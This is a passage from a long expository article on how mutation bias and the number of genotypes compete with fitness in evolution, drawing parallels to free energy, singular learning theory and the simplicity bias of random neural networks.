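Most useful mutants die out by chance while they are still few. Suppose a mutant leaves 1 + s times as many offspring as the others on average, where s is its selective advantage. If s is small but well above 1/N, a single mutant has a probability of about 2s of reaching fixation. Mutants that will eventually take over therefore arise at a rate of about NLμφ × 2s. When mutations are rare, the odds that form 1 reaches fixation before form 2 are

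φ₁s₁ / φ₂s₂

Martin, Schaper and colleagues derive this ratio in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation* (2024) and note that it is equivalent to a result Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus published in 2001.

Suppose the common form has φ = 10⁻³ and an advantage of 1%, while the rare form has φ = 10⁻⁶ and an advantage of 10%. The common form arises a thousand times as often and each of its mutants is a tenth as likely to succeed, so it is about 100 times as likely to win. Even if every mutant with the rare form were certain to take over, the common form would still be about 20 times as likely to win.

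The result changes when both forms are always present. In a population of a billion that produces ten million mutants per generation, the common form arises 10,000 times per generation and the rare form ten times. The rare form starts a thousand times less numerous, but its numbers grow about 9% faster per generation than the common form's. Without later mutations, it would catch up in about 80 generations. The common form would need more than 1,000 generations to make up half the population, so the rare, fitter form wins.

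Cano and Payne, in *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution*, call the two situations "first-come-first-served" and "pick-the-winner". In the first, the common form may win only temporarily. If a single mutation can turn it into the fitter form, the population can still improve later, and bias has only delayed the fitter form. The population can be stuck for much longer if every route between the two forms passes through something less fit.

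### Bursts of repeated mutants

The odds above are based on mutants of each form arriving independently at a steady average rate. When NLμ is well below 1, they often arrive in bursts.

In such a population, nearly all individuals have the same genotype. The population moves to another genotype with the same phenotype only when a neutral mutant takes over by chance. If a fraction ρ of mutations are neutral, such mutants arise at a rate of NLμρ per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over. The population therefore moves about once every 1/(Lμρ) generations.

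An RNA sequence has 3L neighbours, because each of its L letters can change into three others. The population produces any particular neighbour about once every 3/(Nμ) generations. Dividing the first time by the second gives the average number of times that each neighbour arises before the population moves on:

M = N / (3Lρ)

A portal to a new phenotype is a genotype one mutation away from it. In the four-digit map with the stop signal "11", for example, 1111 is the only portal from the output 11 to the output 1011. A population produces the new phenotype about M times while it is at a portal, and never between portals.

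In one simulation, Martin and colleagues modelled a population of 1,000 RNA sequences, each 12 letters long, with a mutation rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per letter. The population stayed at each genotype for about 12,000 generations and produced each neighbour about every 150 generations, or roughly 80 times per stay. Martin and colleagues counted how often one new shape appeared in successive windows of 3,000 generations. If the mutants had arisen independently, most windows would have had a count within one standard deviation of the average. Only 0.18% did, while 73% fell below that range and 27% above it.

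Bursts make fitness less important. According to the paper's formula, a mutant with a 5% advantage has an 88% chance of taking over during a burst of 78 mutants, and one with a 50% advantage has a 98% chance. The population spends most of its time waiting for a portal, and a higher advantage does not shorten that wait. In simulations without bursts, raising the advantage about a hundredfold cut the average time to fixation by a factor of 62. In the RNA map, it cut the time by a factor of only 2.6.

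Raising the advantage far above 1/M makes little further difference. For a gene of 1,000 letters in a population of 100,000, 1/M is around 1%. Martin and colleagues suggest that bursts may help explain why, despite selection, natural RNA shapes and protein complexes occur in nearly the proportions that random sampling predicts.

No one has yet tested this in living populations. Mutation appears to be rare enough for bursts to occur in vertebrate genes of up to about 1,000 letters, but not in most microbes, which are the easiest organisms to evolve in a laboratory. To observe a burst directly, researchers would also have to know the genotype and phenotype of every individual, including mutants that soon disappear.

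### Long genomes, large populations and changing environments

When the population size N is smaller than the genome length L, the population usually moves to a new genotype before mutation has produced most neighbours of the old one. The same mutants rarely recur, so the simple formulas for discovery time and odds apply. In RNA, some clustering remains because the portals to a given shape tend to lie close together.

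At the other extreme, many different mutants arise in every generation (NLμ much greater than 1), so a phenotype with φ above 1/(NLμ) is likely to be present from the start. Schaper and Louis simulated 1,000 individuals that produced 120 mutants per generation, and phenotypes above this threshold typically appeared within one or two generations. Rarer phenotypes still took about as long as the formula predicts. A large supply of mutations therefore lets selection act on more forms, but forms far below the threshold are still missing. At very high mutation rates, a robust form can also beat a fitter but more fragile one, an effect called survival of the flattest.

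The environment may also change before the rare form appears. Suppose it changes every 10,000 generations and the population produces one mutant per generation. A form with φ = 10⁻⁶ has about a 1% chance of appearing in that time. If it has a 10% fitness advantage, its chance of both appearing and going on to take over is only about 0.2%. A form with φ = 10⁻³ appears about ten times, and with a 1% advantage it has about an 18% chance of producing a mutant that goes on to take over. In this example, bias nearly rules out the rare form, but the common form usually fails to take over too.

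| Situation | How new forms arrive | What mostly decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Rare mutations, N well above L | in bursts with long gaps | bias, once both advantages are well above L/N |
| Rare mutations, N below L | one at a time | frequency of arrival multiplied by advantage |
| Many mutants per generation | common forms are always present | selection among the forms present |
| Environment changes before the rare form appears | only common forms are likely to arrive | bias |

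### Simulations with two fitter forms

Schaper and Louis tested the "arrival of the frequent" on RNA of length 12. A population of 1,000 began with a shape that 1,932 sequences produce. Two other shapes were fitter, one common and one rare. A mutation had a 6.7% chance of producing the common shape and a 0.15% chance of producing the rare one, a ratio of about 45. No single mutation led from one of these two shapes to the other. The common shape had a fitness advantage of 0.2%, and the rare shape's advantage varied from 0.2% upward. Each run continued until one of the two took over the population.

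The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Higher mutation rates made the rare shape more likely to appear at least once, but its fitness did not affect whether it appeared. The common shape had only a small advantage, so a single mutant had about a 0.4% chance of fixation, but it arose so often that it usually took over anyway. By the simple odds formula, the rare shape would need an advantage about 45 times as large, or 9%, for an even chance when mutations are rare.

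Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two shapes whose values of φ differed by a factor of 32. They compared the real RNA map with simplified versions, including one in which mutants arrived at a constant average rate. Raising the rare shape's relative advantage made it more likely to win in every version, but the effect was much smaller in versions where mutants arrived in bursts.

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* applies a similar test to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised to demonstrate the power of selection. Eight whole numbers set the directions and lengths of a figure's lines, and a ninth sets how many times it branches. Limiting the first eight to values from −3 to 3 and the ninth to values from 1 to 8 gives 46,118,408 genotypes. Drawn on a grid of 30 by 30 pixels, these produce about 9.8 million different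 figures.

The population had 500 individuals and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁴ per number, which gives 0.45 mutants per generation. Only the starting figure and two fitter ones, one common and one rare, could survive. At this rate, the common figure should arise about once every 230 generations and the rare one about once every 11,700. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of advantages. For all the advantages tested, the rare figure was unlikely to appear before the first takeover. It appeared slightly more often when the common figure had an advantage of only 2%, because the common figure then took longer to spread.

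About nine million of the 9.8 million figures come from two genotypes each, so phenotype bias does not favor any of them over the others. Most of the figures Dawkins used as illustrations are probably among these. The bias helps explain why evolution might produce a simple figure instead of an elaborate one, but not why it would produce one elaborate figure instead of another.

Selection can also reach a very rare form if the intermediate forms are useful. One beetle-like biomorph comes from only four genotypes, about one in every 11.5 million. The shortest route to it from a single dot takes 13 mutations, with 18 possible mutations at each step. If selection kept every correct step and rejected everything else, the population would need to try only about 234 mutations on average. This requires a fitness advantage at every step, which may not exist in nature. Routes that include neutral mutations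 can pass through fewer new forms, so fewer steps have to be improvements.

### A gene network that evolution rarely finds

The two-peak simulations allow only three phenotypes to survive. Catalán, Manrubia and Cuesta studied a less restricted case in *Populations of genetic circuits are unable to find the fittest solution* (2020), using toyLIFE, a simplified model of a cell. A genotype is a string of 40 binary digits that describes two genes. The model computes how the genes' proteins fold and which genes they switch on or off, then simulates a row of 31 cells for 100 time steps. About 10¹² genotypes produce 2,152 gene networks but only 176 patterns of gene activity.

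In the first experiment, the fittest pattern was one in which every cell keeps producing the same protein. Sixteen equally fit networks can produce this pattern, yet 93% of 10,000 runs ended with the same one. That network is by far the most common of the 16, accounting for about 18% of all genotypes. It is also very simple, because it gives the same output whatever the input. Selection explains why the populations reached the pattern, but the preference for this network among equally fit ones is due to bias.

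The second experiment made a rare pattern the fittest. A pattern's fitness was the fraction of the 3,100 cell states (31 cells at each of 100 times) that matched the target. Each of the 1,000 runs had a population of 10,000 and lasted 100,000 mutations.

| Final pattern | Genotypes that produce it | Fitness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5,312 | 1 | 3% |
| Near match | about 160 million | 0.991 | 84% |
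| Poor match | about 136 million | 0.54 | 8% |

The near match differs from the target in only about 28 cell states. A single mutation can turn it into the target, but only 0.0005% of the mutations that change the near match's pattern do so. These runs are therefore a good example of the arrival of the frequent, although longer runs would presumably reach the target more often.

Populations with the poor match were stuck for another reason. No single mutation leads from that pattern to either of the better ones, and the intermediate forms are less fit. Bias explains only how populations got there, because the pattern is common and so easy to find.

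Catalán and colleagues then made each of the 176 patterns the target in turn. The chance of reaching the target fell steeply as targets became rarer. On their fitted curve, a pattern has a 50% chance of being reached if about 430,000 genotypes, or roughly four in every ten million, produce it, but individual patterns varied widely around the curve.

Selection succeeds more often in other simulations. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports simulations with 200 random assignments of fitness to RNA shapes and 1,000 populations for each assignment. Under the standard base-pairing rules, an average of more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness. This map has only a few dozen shapes, so the fittest one is probably much easier to find than a rare toyLIFE pattern. The percentage also includes any populations that reached a more common shape before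 the fittest one.

### Is mutation too weak to oppose selection?

Around 1930 two founders of population genetics, Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, argued that mutation is too weak to push evolution against selection. Suppose mutation turns a useful gene variant into a harmful one at a rate of one in a million per generation, and the harmful variant reduces fitness by 1%. In an organism with one copy of each gene, mutation and selection balance when only about one individual in 10,000 has the harmful variant. Mutation would have to be thousands of times faster to make that variant common.

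Yampolsky and Stoltzfus replied that this argument treats mutation only as a pressure on existing variants, whereas mutation also introduces new ones. In their model, a population could climb either of two fitness peaks, and mutations leading to the lower peak were more common. This made populations more likely to end up on the lower peak, although the effect weakened as the supply of mutations grew.

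The two arguments are compatible. In Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's model, both variants are improvements, and the difference in mutation rates affects which one arrives in time to spread. Mutation does not make a harmful variant spread. It could therefore influence the course of adaptation even if Fisher and Haldane were right that it rarely overcomes selection directly.

### Evidence from biased DNA mutations

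Some DNA changes happen more often than others, whatever their effect on the organism. This mutation bias differs from phenotype bias, which arises because some phenotypes are produced by more genotypes than others, but both make some new forms appear more often. Studies of mutation bias can therefore test whether how often forms appear influences adaptation, although they do not measure the strength of phenotype bias.

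The best-known mutation bias favours transitions over transversions. The DNA letters A and G belong to one chemical group, and C and T to another. A transition replaces a letter with the other member of its group, while a transversion replaces it with a letter from the other group. Only four of the 12 possible changes are transitions, so they would make up a third of mutations if all changes were equally likely. In many organisms, they make up more than a third. Cano and Payne cite evidence that this bias has influenced antibiotic resistance in tuberculosis bacteria and the evolution of haemoglobin in high-altitude birds.

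They also simulated evolution using measurements of how strongly 746 proteins bind to short DNA sequences, treating stronger binding as fitter. In some cases, the routes to the strongest binding consisted mostly of transversions. When mutations were rare, populations in these cases had a 12% chance of reaching the strongest binding with a strong bias toward transitions, and a 31% chance with a strong bias toward transversions. A bias can therefore help a population find the fittest form if it favours the mutations that lead there. When many mutants were present at once, mutation bias did not affect whether populations reached the strongest binding, as expected from the theory.

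In 2019 the evolutionary biologists Erik Svensson and David Berger argued that there was little evidence that mutation bias is an independent cause of adaptation. They accepted that it can affect the outcome in small populations with little existing variation, but considered this fully consistent with standard theory. They also pointed out that past selection can shape the effects of mutations, so an apparent mutation bias may partly result from selection.

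The first objection mostly concerns how often the necessary conditions occur, since the models also predict that bias matters less when variation is plentiful. The second applies better to some maps than to others, because selection may have altered how an embryo responds to mutations but probably not the chemistry of RNA folding.

Much of the more recent evidence comes from bacteria. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* (Horton and Taylor, 2023) describes a study by Cano and others, which found that the adaptive mutations of yeast, *E. coli* and tuberculosis bacteria reflect known mutation biases. Such comparisons don't rule out that the more common mutations are also more beneficial.

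A 2021 experiment by Horton, Taylor and colleagues addressed this problem more directly. They studied bacteria that had lost the ability to swim. In one strain, more than 95% of populations regained it through the same single-letter mutation. After the researchers made six nearby DNA changes that left the protein unchanged, none regained swimming that way. Making the opposite changes in a related strain raised the share of populations with the mutation from 0% to 80%. Because the protein was the same, the mutation's benefit probably was too, so the most likely explanation is that the changes altered the local mutation rate.

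Selection can also overcome mutation bias in bacteria. Horton and Taylor note that bacterial mutation tends to replace G and C with A and T, possibly in all species, yet some genomes remain rich in G and C. We would expect this kind of result from Fisher and Haldane's argument.

The order of arrival can matter even in bacterial populations that are not tiny. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* has a mutation rate of about 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per DNA letter per generation. If all changes to a letter are equally likely, one particular change takes a median of about 22 generations to appear among a billion cells, but about 2,200 among ten million. In the smaller population, a useful mutation at a site that mutates 100 times as fast would typically appear after about 22 generations, and could take over long before the slower mutation arrived.

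## How do free fitness and free energy weigh quality against number?

A common form can take over because a fitter one has not appeared yet. Given unlimited time, the population would find the fitter form, and would occasionally lose it when a less fit mutant spread by chance. The share of time the population spends with each form then depends on the form's fitness and on how many genotypes produce it. Free fitness combines these two factors into one quantity. Free energy, a closely related quantity in Bayesian statistics, weighs how well a model fits the data against how many parameter settings fit about equally well.

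### Gaining and losing a fitter genotype

If each mutation dies out or takes over before the next one arises, the population moves from one shared genotype to another in jumps.

Suppose two genotypes, A and B, mutate into each other at the same rate, and B is 1% fitter. In the Moran model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. With 100 individuals, a single B mutant among As has a 1.57% chance of taking over, and a single A mutant among Bs has a 0.59% chance. A population of As is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to switch to B as a population of Bs is to switch to A. In the long run, switches in the two directions happen equally often, so the population spends about 2.7 times as long at B as at A.

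That ratio is 1.01⁹⁹, the fitness ratio raised to the power N − 1. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, explain why it has to be a power. If the jumps between every pair of genotypes balance, the ratio for A and C must equal the ratio for A and B times the ratio for B and C, whatever the three fitnesses are. Only a power of the fitness ratio has this property. If mutation alone would make all genotypes equally common, the long-run probability of a genotype with fitness f is therefore

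P(genotype) ∝ f^ν

The exponent ν grows with population size N. It is N − 1 in the Moran model and about 2(N − 1) in the haploid Wright–Fisher model, where each individual has one copy of each gene and a new generation replaces the old one all at once. The logarithm of the ratio stays within 5% of the Wright–Fisher formula even when one genotype is ten times as fit as the other.

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, had already derived the result for the Moran model. They also noticed that harmful mutations must take over the population as often as helpful ones at equilibrium, because a drop in fitness balances every rise.

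All the genotypes in a neutral set have the same fitness, so we can add up their probabilities. If G(p) is the number of genotypes that produce phenotype p, its long-run probability is proportional to G(p) × f(p)^ν. Taking the logarithm and dividing by ν gives the free fitness:

Φ(p) = ln f(p) + (1/ν) ln G(p)

*A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* (Khatri and Goldstein, 2015) uses this form. The phenotype with the highest free fitness is the most likely at equilibrium.

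The term "free fitness" comes from the biologist Yoh Iwasa, whose paper *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988) defined it for a whole probability distribution as an average (often of log fitness) plus an entropy term. The paper showed that free fitness rises until equilibrium. The distribution describes the spread of outcomes over many possible histories, so a single population can still move to a form with lower free fitness.

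### How large a population has to be

Suppose one form is 1% fitter than another but a million times rarer. It becomes the more likely of the two when 1.01^ν exceeds a million, which requires

ν > ln(10⁶) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390

In the Wright–Fisher model, the common form and the fitter form are equally likely when the population is about 700. With 500 individuals, the common form is about 49 times as likely as the fitter one, while with 1,000 the fitter form is about 430 times as likely as the common one.

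These populations are small, and in a population of 100,000 individuals, a fitness advantage of 0.007% makes up for being a million times rarer. So at equilibrium in a large population, the number of genotypes matters mainly among forms that are almost equally fit. If their fitnesses are exactly equal, the probabilities are proportional to the numbers of genotypes, whatever the value of ν.

Khatri and Goldstein applied free fitness to proteins that switch genes on by binding to DNA. They represented the protein and its binding site as strings of 0s and 1s, and assumed the pair works best when the strings match at every position. Mismatches can occur in many more ways than a perfect match, so the entropy term pulls the population away from the optimum.

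If r mismatches between strings of 20 digits reduce fitness by about 0.05% × r², the formula for organisms with two copies of each gene gives 8 as the most likely number of mismatches in a population of 10, 4 in a population of 100 and 1 in a population of 1,000. Without selection, the most likely number would be 10. Khatri and Goldstein use this to explain why small, separated populations might become different species faster. Proteins in small populations already bind DNA less well, so it takes fewer further changes for one population's protein to stop binding the other's DNA.

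A similar argument may apply to bacteria that live inside other cells and have small effective populations. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* (Mendez, Fritsche and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence that these bacteria have less stable proteins than their free-living relatives. Unstable sequences greatly outnumber stable ones, and selection in a small population is too weak to offset the difference in number.

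### Survival of the flattest

Free fitness accounts for the number of genotypes but not for how they are connected. These connections start to matter when mutation is frequent, because a population then constantly loses offspring to harmful mutations.

Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate more quickly*, give the long-run growth rate of a large population with fitness f, genome length L, mutation rate μ per letter and robustness ρ:

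h = f × (1 − μL(1 − ρ))

The formula assumes that mutants with any other phenotype leave almost no offspring. If one phenotype is 1% fitter than another but has a robustness of 0.3 compared with the other's 0.5, the two grow equally fast when μL is about 0.05, or one mutation per 20 genomes per generation. Above that rate, the less fit phenotype grows faster.

This effect is called survival of the flattest because, when fitness is pictured as a landscape, a robust form sits on a broad, flat hill. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001) demonstrated it with self-copying computer programs. Forty ancestors each gave rise to two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two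 programs in each of these 12 pairs competed, raising the mutation rate switched the advantage to the slower one.

*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) reports the same reversal in two populations of an animal virus. The faster-growing population won under normal conditions, but the slower-growing, more robust one won once the dose of a mutation-causing drug passed about 30 micrograms per millilitre. The winner still carried more mutations than its rival, so it had not simply kept the drug out of its genome. Harmful mutations arose at statistically similar rates in both populations, but the average one reduced log fitness by about 0.06 in the robust population and 0.44 in the other. This robustness differs slightly from the kind in the formula, which counts only mutations with no effect.

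Large neutral sets tend to be robust, so number and robustness often, but not always, favour the same phenotype. In *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, Kikuchi (2024) simulated networks of 40 genes with 120 connections, and counted a network as fit if an input signal strongly raised its output. Most randomly sampled networks of very high fitness were one-way switches, which stay on after the signal has gone. Evolution produced far fewer of these switches than random sampling did at the same fitness, so counting genotypes would have predicted the wrong phenotype. One such switch would have failed if it lost any one of 109 of its connections.

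More mutation does not always favor the broader, flatter peak either. In *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models* (2009), when the genome exceeds a critical length, more mutation drives the population off the high, narrow peak, but it then scatters across the landscape and never settles on the broader one.

### Between rare and frequent mutation

With rare mutation, every jump between genotypes balances its reverse, so one quantity is enough to predict the equilibrium. For other mutation rates, Rao and Leibler (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness*, compared the probability of each possible change in the make-up of a large population with that of the reverse change. Part of the difference behaves like a change in height on a landscape. Changes in height must sum to zero around any loop that returns the population to its starting point, but the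 rest of the difference may not, so in general no landscape captures the whole process.

The part of free fitness that behaves like height includes a term that favours types whose mutants also reproduce well. Rao and Leibler illustrated this with a 12-by-12 grid in which each square was a type that could mutate into its neighbours. Several islands of fast-reproducing types were surrounded by slow ones. All the fast types reproduced equally quickly, so selection did not directly reward robustness to mutation, yet the population was about 10,000 times as likely to be in a compact square island as in a thin strip.

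### The Bayesian counterpart

Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which gives every setting of a network's weights a probability before any data arrive. It multiplies each probability by how likely that setting makes the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. The total before rescaling is the evidence, and free energy is minus its logarithm:

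F = −ln(evidence)

We can also calculate the free energy F for part of weight space, such as the region around one solution. Of two regions, the one with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability.

The single neuron described earlier, with 12 settings for "always 0" and one for most other functions, shows the trade-off. Suppose each training label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each additional label a function gets right then makes it 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely. A function with one setting that gets one more label right than "always 0" is still less probable, because 9 is less than 12. If it gets two more right, it is more probable, because 81 is greater than 12.

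If a function has prior probability P₀ and an average loss of L over n examples, its free energy is nL − ln P₀, where loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the function gives to the right answer. Dividing this free energy by −n gives −L + (1/n) ln P₀, which has the same form as free fitness.

### Effective complexity

In a real network the weights vary continuously, and small changes usually alter the loss slightly. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to handle such cases. Its central formula, which appears in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), is approximately

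F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss at the best setting in the region. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as we demand a better fit. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

For example, let the minimum loss be 0:

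- With one weight w and a loss of w², the good settings lie between −√ε and √ε. Their volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is ½.
- With a loss of w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is ¼.
- With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1.
- If the second weight has no effect, the loss is just w₁² and λ falls back to ½.

A model with d weights and one sharply defined best setting has λ = d/2. Redundant weights lower λ, so λ serves as a measure of effective complexity. After n examples, settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum are still plausible. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that volume gives the formula's second term, λ ln n.

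If a more accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ 10 higher, it has the lower free energy when 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about n = 9,100. The switch is sharp, since by the formula the simple solution is about 19,000 times as probable as the accurate one at 8,000 examples, while the accurate one is about 2,700 times as probable at 10,000.

The exact point of the switch is less certain than these odds imply, because the full formula, restated in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), also has a term in ln ln n and one that stays bounded as n grows. If the bounded terms for the two solutions differed by 10 in favour of the simple one, the switch would happen at about 10,200 examples instead.

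### How well do the terms match?

| Evolution with rare mutation | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| genotype | one setting of the weights |
| long-run share under mutation alone | prior probability |
| log fitness, ln f | minus the loss, −L |
| ν, roughly proportional to population size | number of examples, n |
| log number of genotypes, ln G | ln P₀ for a function; −λ ln n for a region of weights |
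| long-run probability | posterior probability |
| free fitness, Φ | minus free energy per example, −F/n |

Free fitness and free energy have the same form when a fixed set of weight settings computes exactly the same function. The match is looser for a region of weights, because the volume of plausible settings shrinks as data accumulate. A larger population does not change the odds among equally fit phenotypes, whereas more data increasingly favours the solution with lower λ among those with equal loss. If two solutions' values of λ differ by 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples multiplies the odds in favour of the lower one by ten.

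Evolution behaves more like a network when genotypes differ slightly in fitness instead of forming sharp-edged neutral sets. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (Kinney, 2026) studies landscapes in which each position in a sequence adds its own amount to log fitness. It defines "free fitness" as the logarithm of the sum of f^ν over all genotypes, where f is fitness. This corresponds directly to the log evidence. As ν grows, fewer genotypes near the maximum fitness carry most of the weight. In a typical case, doubling ν cuts the expected shortfall from the maximum log fitness to a quarter, but doubling the data only roughly halves a network's average excess loss within a region.

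#### Population size and data

In physics, a system at high temperature is often in one of many high-energy states, and cooling concentrates it in the few with the lowest energy. Raising ν has the same effect on evolution as cooling, so 1/ν acts as a temperature. Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, point out that this analogy depends on mutation being rare and the environment staying constant.

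A growing population eventually violates the first condition. Manhart and colleagues require μ to be at most 1/(LN ln N). For a gene of 1,000 letters and the mutation rate of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* given earlier, that limits N to about 800,000, which is small for a bacterial population. When mutation is frequent, Blundell and colleagues instead treat the number of mutations per genome, μL, as the temperature. Adding individuals lowers 1/ν but doesn't change μL, so population size acts as an inverse temperature only when mutation is rare.

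Population size also has a different effect from the amount of data. A larger population reduces the role of chance without changing which phenotypes are fit, whereas more training examples reduce the influence of the prior and also provide new information about the right answer. A closer counterpart to ν is the weight a learner gives to a fixed set of data. Statisticians vary this weight by raising the probability of the data to a power β, which replaces nL with βnL. The formulas allow other pairings too, and Vanchurin and colleagues match population size with the number of neurons.

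#### Equilibrium

Free fitness differs from the arrival of the frequent mainly in timescale, because free fitness describes populations at equilibrium. In the toyLIFE simulations described earlier, the near match was 0.9% less fit than the target but had about 30,000 times as many genotypes. If the formula applies to these values, the two should be equally likely when ν is about 1,140. The populations were much larger than that, so the target should have been overwhelmingly more likely at equilibrium, yet few runs reached it.

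The near match therefore won because time was too short, not because it had higher free fitness. The form that is 1% fitter but a million times rarer can take a very long time to win. In a population of 1,000 that produces one mutant every 100 generations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of having the rare form, it would take about 5 billion generations on average before such a mutant took over.

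When a common form beats a fitter one, we cannot tell from the result alone whether its larger number of genotypes outweighed the other form's fitness or the population had too little time to reach the fitter form. Running the experiment for longer would help, because only the effect of limited time should fade. The same ambiguity exists for a trained network, since a posterior describes where a learner should end up but not how long it takes to get there.

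### Measuring λ during training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, but researchers can estimate it by sampling weights, using a result from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). When the data from n examples are weighted by β = 1/ln n, the total loss of the sampled weights exceeds the minimum by about λ ln n on average. If λ is 10 and n is 10,000, the excess is about 92, or 0.009 per example. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) describes a version that samples at two values of β and subtracts one average loss from the other, which cancels the unknown minimum.

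Researchers obtain a local learning coefficient (local λ) for a network in training by sampling only close to its current weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) used it to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. The local λ tracked the onset of generalisation, and the way it changed during training correlated with how severe the grokking was. The paper interprets this as competition between two regions with similar training loss but different λ.

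That interpretation needs an extra step, because Watanabe's formula predicts a switch as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking happens during training on a fixed set of examples. A difference in free energy could explain why the network eventually settles in one region, but not when it moves there. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a rule from chemistry for the timing, in which the rate of a transition falls exponentially with the height of the barrier to be crossed. The paper also measured how λ changes with the difficulty of the problem in several small models. Some of the results followed known scaling laws and others deviated from the theory.

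Errors in the estimates of λ could explain some deviations, so known values are a useful check. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ for one class of networks, which can reveal overestimates but not underestimates.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a separate small Bayesian model, so λ can be measured even if gradient descent does not sample from the posterior over the whole network. A low λ at the end of training shows that the network reached a region where many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, but not that the network ended up there for that reason, or that the function found there has a short description.

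## Do random neural networks compute simple functions?

A function can be produced by many weight settings without being simple. To test whether the functions produced by the most settings are also simple, researchers repeatedly draw a network's weights at random, without training it, and look at which functions it computes. In common kinds of network, the most frequent functions are simple. But this bias depends on how the network is built and how large its weights are, and some random networks compute functions that look like noise.

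### Measuring the prior over functions

A network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, has 128 possible input patterns. Measuring its prior over functions takes three steps:

1. Draw every weight at random, for example from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).
2. Feed in all 128 patterns in numerical order and write down the output for each, 0 or 1. The resulting string of 128 bits identifies the function.
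3. Repeat this many times and count how often each string appears.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, the chance that any string would appear twice in 100 million draws would be less than one in 10²².

This line of work began in 2018, when Valle Pérez and colleagues took up to ten billion samples from a network with two hidden layers (those between input and output) of 40 neurons each. The neurons were ReLUs, a common type that outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Many functions appeared repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed the formula 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r). By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the millionth about one in 89 million.

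If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the most and least common differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion samples can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

In a sample of 100 million, every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the upper bound on probability fell exponentially with complexity, as it did for RNA. Drawing the weights from different distributions made little difference. But by the formula above, the million most common functions together account for only about 16% of weight space.

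Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested how a larger image network sorted 1,000 photographs into two classes. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to do this, far too many to estimate the probability of each by counting how often it recurs, so the team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as they get wider. Simpler ways of sorting the photographs were again more probable.

### How often a single neuron outputs 1

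Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a single neuron is biased towards low-entropy functions. The coding argument does not show that any particular map is biased.

Their neuron, called a perceptron, is the one described earlier with n inputs and without the added number (the threshold term), so it outputs 1 if its weighted inputs add up to more than zero. Let t be the number of input patterns, out of 2ⁿ, for which the neuron outputs 1. The theorem gives the probability of each t when the weights are random:

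P(t) = 2⁻ⁿ for t = 0, 1, …, 2ⁿ − 1

Every possible value of t is therefore equally likely. The neuron cannot output 1 for all 2ⁿ patterns, because the total for the all-zero pattern is always 0. The main condition is that positive and negative values of each weight are equally likely, whatever the other weights are.

Suppose there are two inputs, and the weights have sizes 3 and 2. There are four ways to choose their signs:

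| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | at least one input is 1 | 3 |
| +3, −2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | copy the first input | 2 |
| −3, +2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | only the second input is 1 | 1 |
| −3, −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 0 |

Each choice of signs has a probability of ¼ and gives a different t. With any number of inputs, the choices are still equally likely and still give different values of t. Ignoring signs, the weights here can make the sums 0, 2, 3 and 5, and t is the number of these sums that exceed the total size of the negative weights. In the third row, the only negative weight has size 3, and only one sum (5) exceeds it, so t is 1. Random weights almost never give two equal sums, so each choice of signs has its own value of t.

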